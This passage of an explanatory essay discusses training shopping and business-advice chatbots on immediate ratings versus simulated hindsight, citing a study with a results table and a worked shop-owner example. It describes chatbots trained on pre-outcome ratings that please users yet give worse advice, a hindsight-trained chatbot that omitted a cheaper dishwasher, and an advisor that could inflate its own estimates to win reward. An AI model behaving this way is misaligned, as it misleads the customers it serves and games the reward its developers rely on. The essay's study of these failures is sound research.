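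The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own small model supplied the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by exaggerating.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after | True utility | Buyers who returned the item |
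|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who hadn't yet seen the outcome rated the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings could not have identified the worse one. This is the strongest evidence here against simply collecting ratings before the outcome.

However, the experiments provide little evidence about attitudes to risk. The chatbot could look up whether a television has 8K resolution, so a bad outcome usually meant bad advice. For the shop owner's new product, a simulator would have to draw a future at random. Half the time, she would see a loss of 4 and rate it −8. Having her rate one simulated future therefore reproduces the bias of real outcome-conditioned ratings, and having her rate many futures one by one reproduces it more precisely. Liang and colleagues leave differences in users'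 risk tolerance to future work.

Their version of hindsight could even add some caution, because it hid the results of rejected options. In the study with people, customers who left without buying could never find out that a product would have suited them. Liang and colleagues also show a failure of this kind. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although another with the same feature cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, and hindsight about that purchase alone would reveal nothing wrong.

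This would be easier to fix in a simulator than in real life, because a simulator could also play out the rejected options. It could also show ten simulated futures as one total, combining hindsight with pooling. The result would then depend heavily on the simulator's odds. The new product beats the standing order on average only if its chance of selling is above 43%, so a simulator that set the chance at 40% would favour the standing order even if the rating curve were perfectly straight.

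### Separating the odds from the attitude

Another way to deal with luck is to measure it and subtract it, but the result depends on whether this happens before or after the owner rates the profit. Luck on the new product is +7 or −7, and her ratings at λ = 2 are 10 or −8. Subtracting luck from the ratings gives 3 or −1, which still averages 1 because luck averages zero. Subtracting luck from the profit before she rates it leaves a profit of 3 either way, which she rates 3.

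Even a partial measurement of outside causes can be enough to change which option rates higher. Suppose we can tell from other shops' sales figures how much of a bad result came from a town-wide slump. If adjusting for the slump shrinks the swing from 7 to 5 in each direction, the new product ties with the standing order at λ = 2, and any further reduction puts it ahead. But the adjustment should cover only what the advisor couldn't have foreseen. If the slump was already in the news when the advisor recommended the product, excusing the loss would teach the advisor to ignore the news.

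If reliable odds are available, the developer doesn't need the owner to rate outcomes. The training program can replace the realized profit with its estimated mean, much as Levy replaced the outcomes of forecasting questions with market prices. For a shop's new product, somebody has to produce that estimate. If the advisor produces it, rewarding the advisor for recommending options with high estimates would encourage it to estimate optimistically.

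It is safer to reward the advisor's forecasts with a proper scoring rule and apply the attitude to risk afterwards, as Che and colleagues did when they had models report confidence and left the penalty for errors until later. Real outcomes can then correct the forecasts without being distorted by the owner's blame. For a single decision, an owner who weighs gains and losses equally should stock the new product if its chance of selling is above 43%, and one who truly counts losses double should do so only above 56%. With a forecast of 50%, the first owner would be advised to stock it and the second to fill the standing order.
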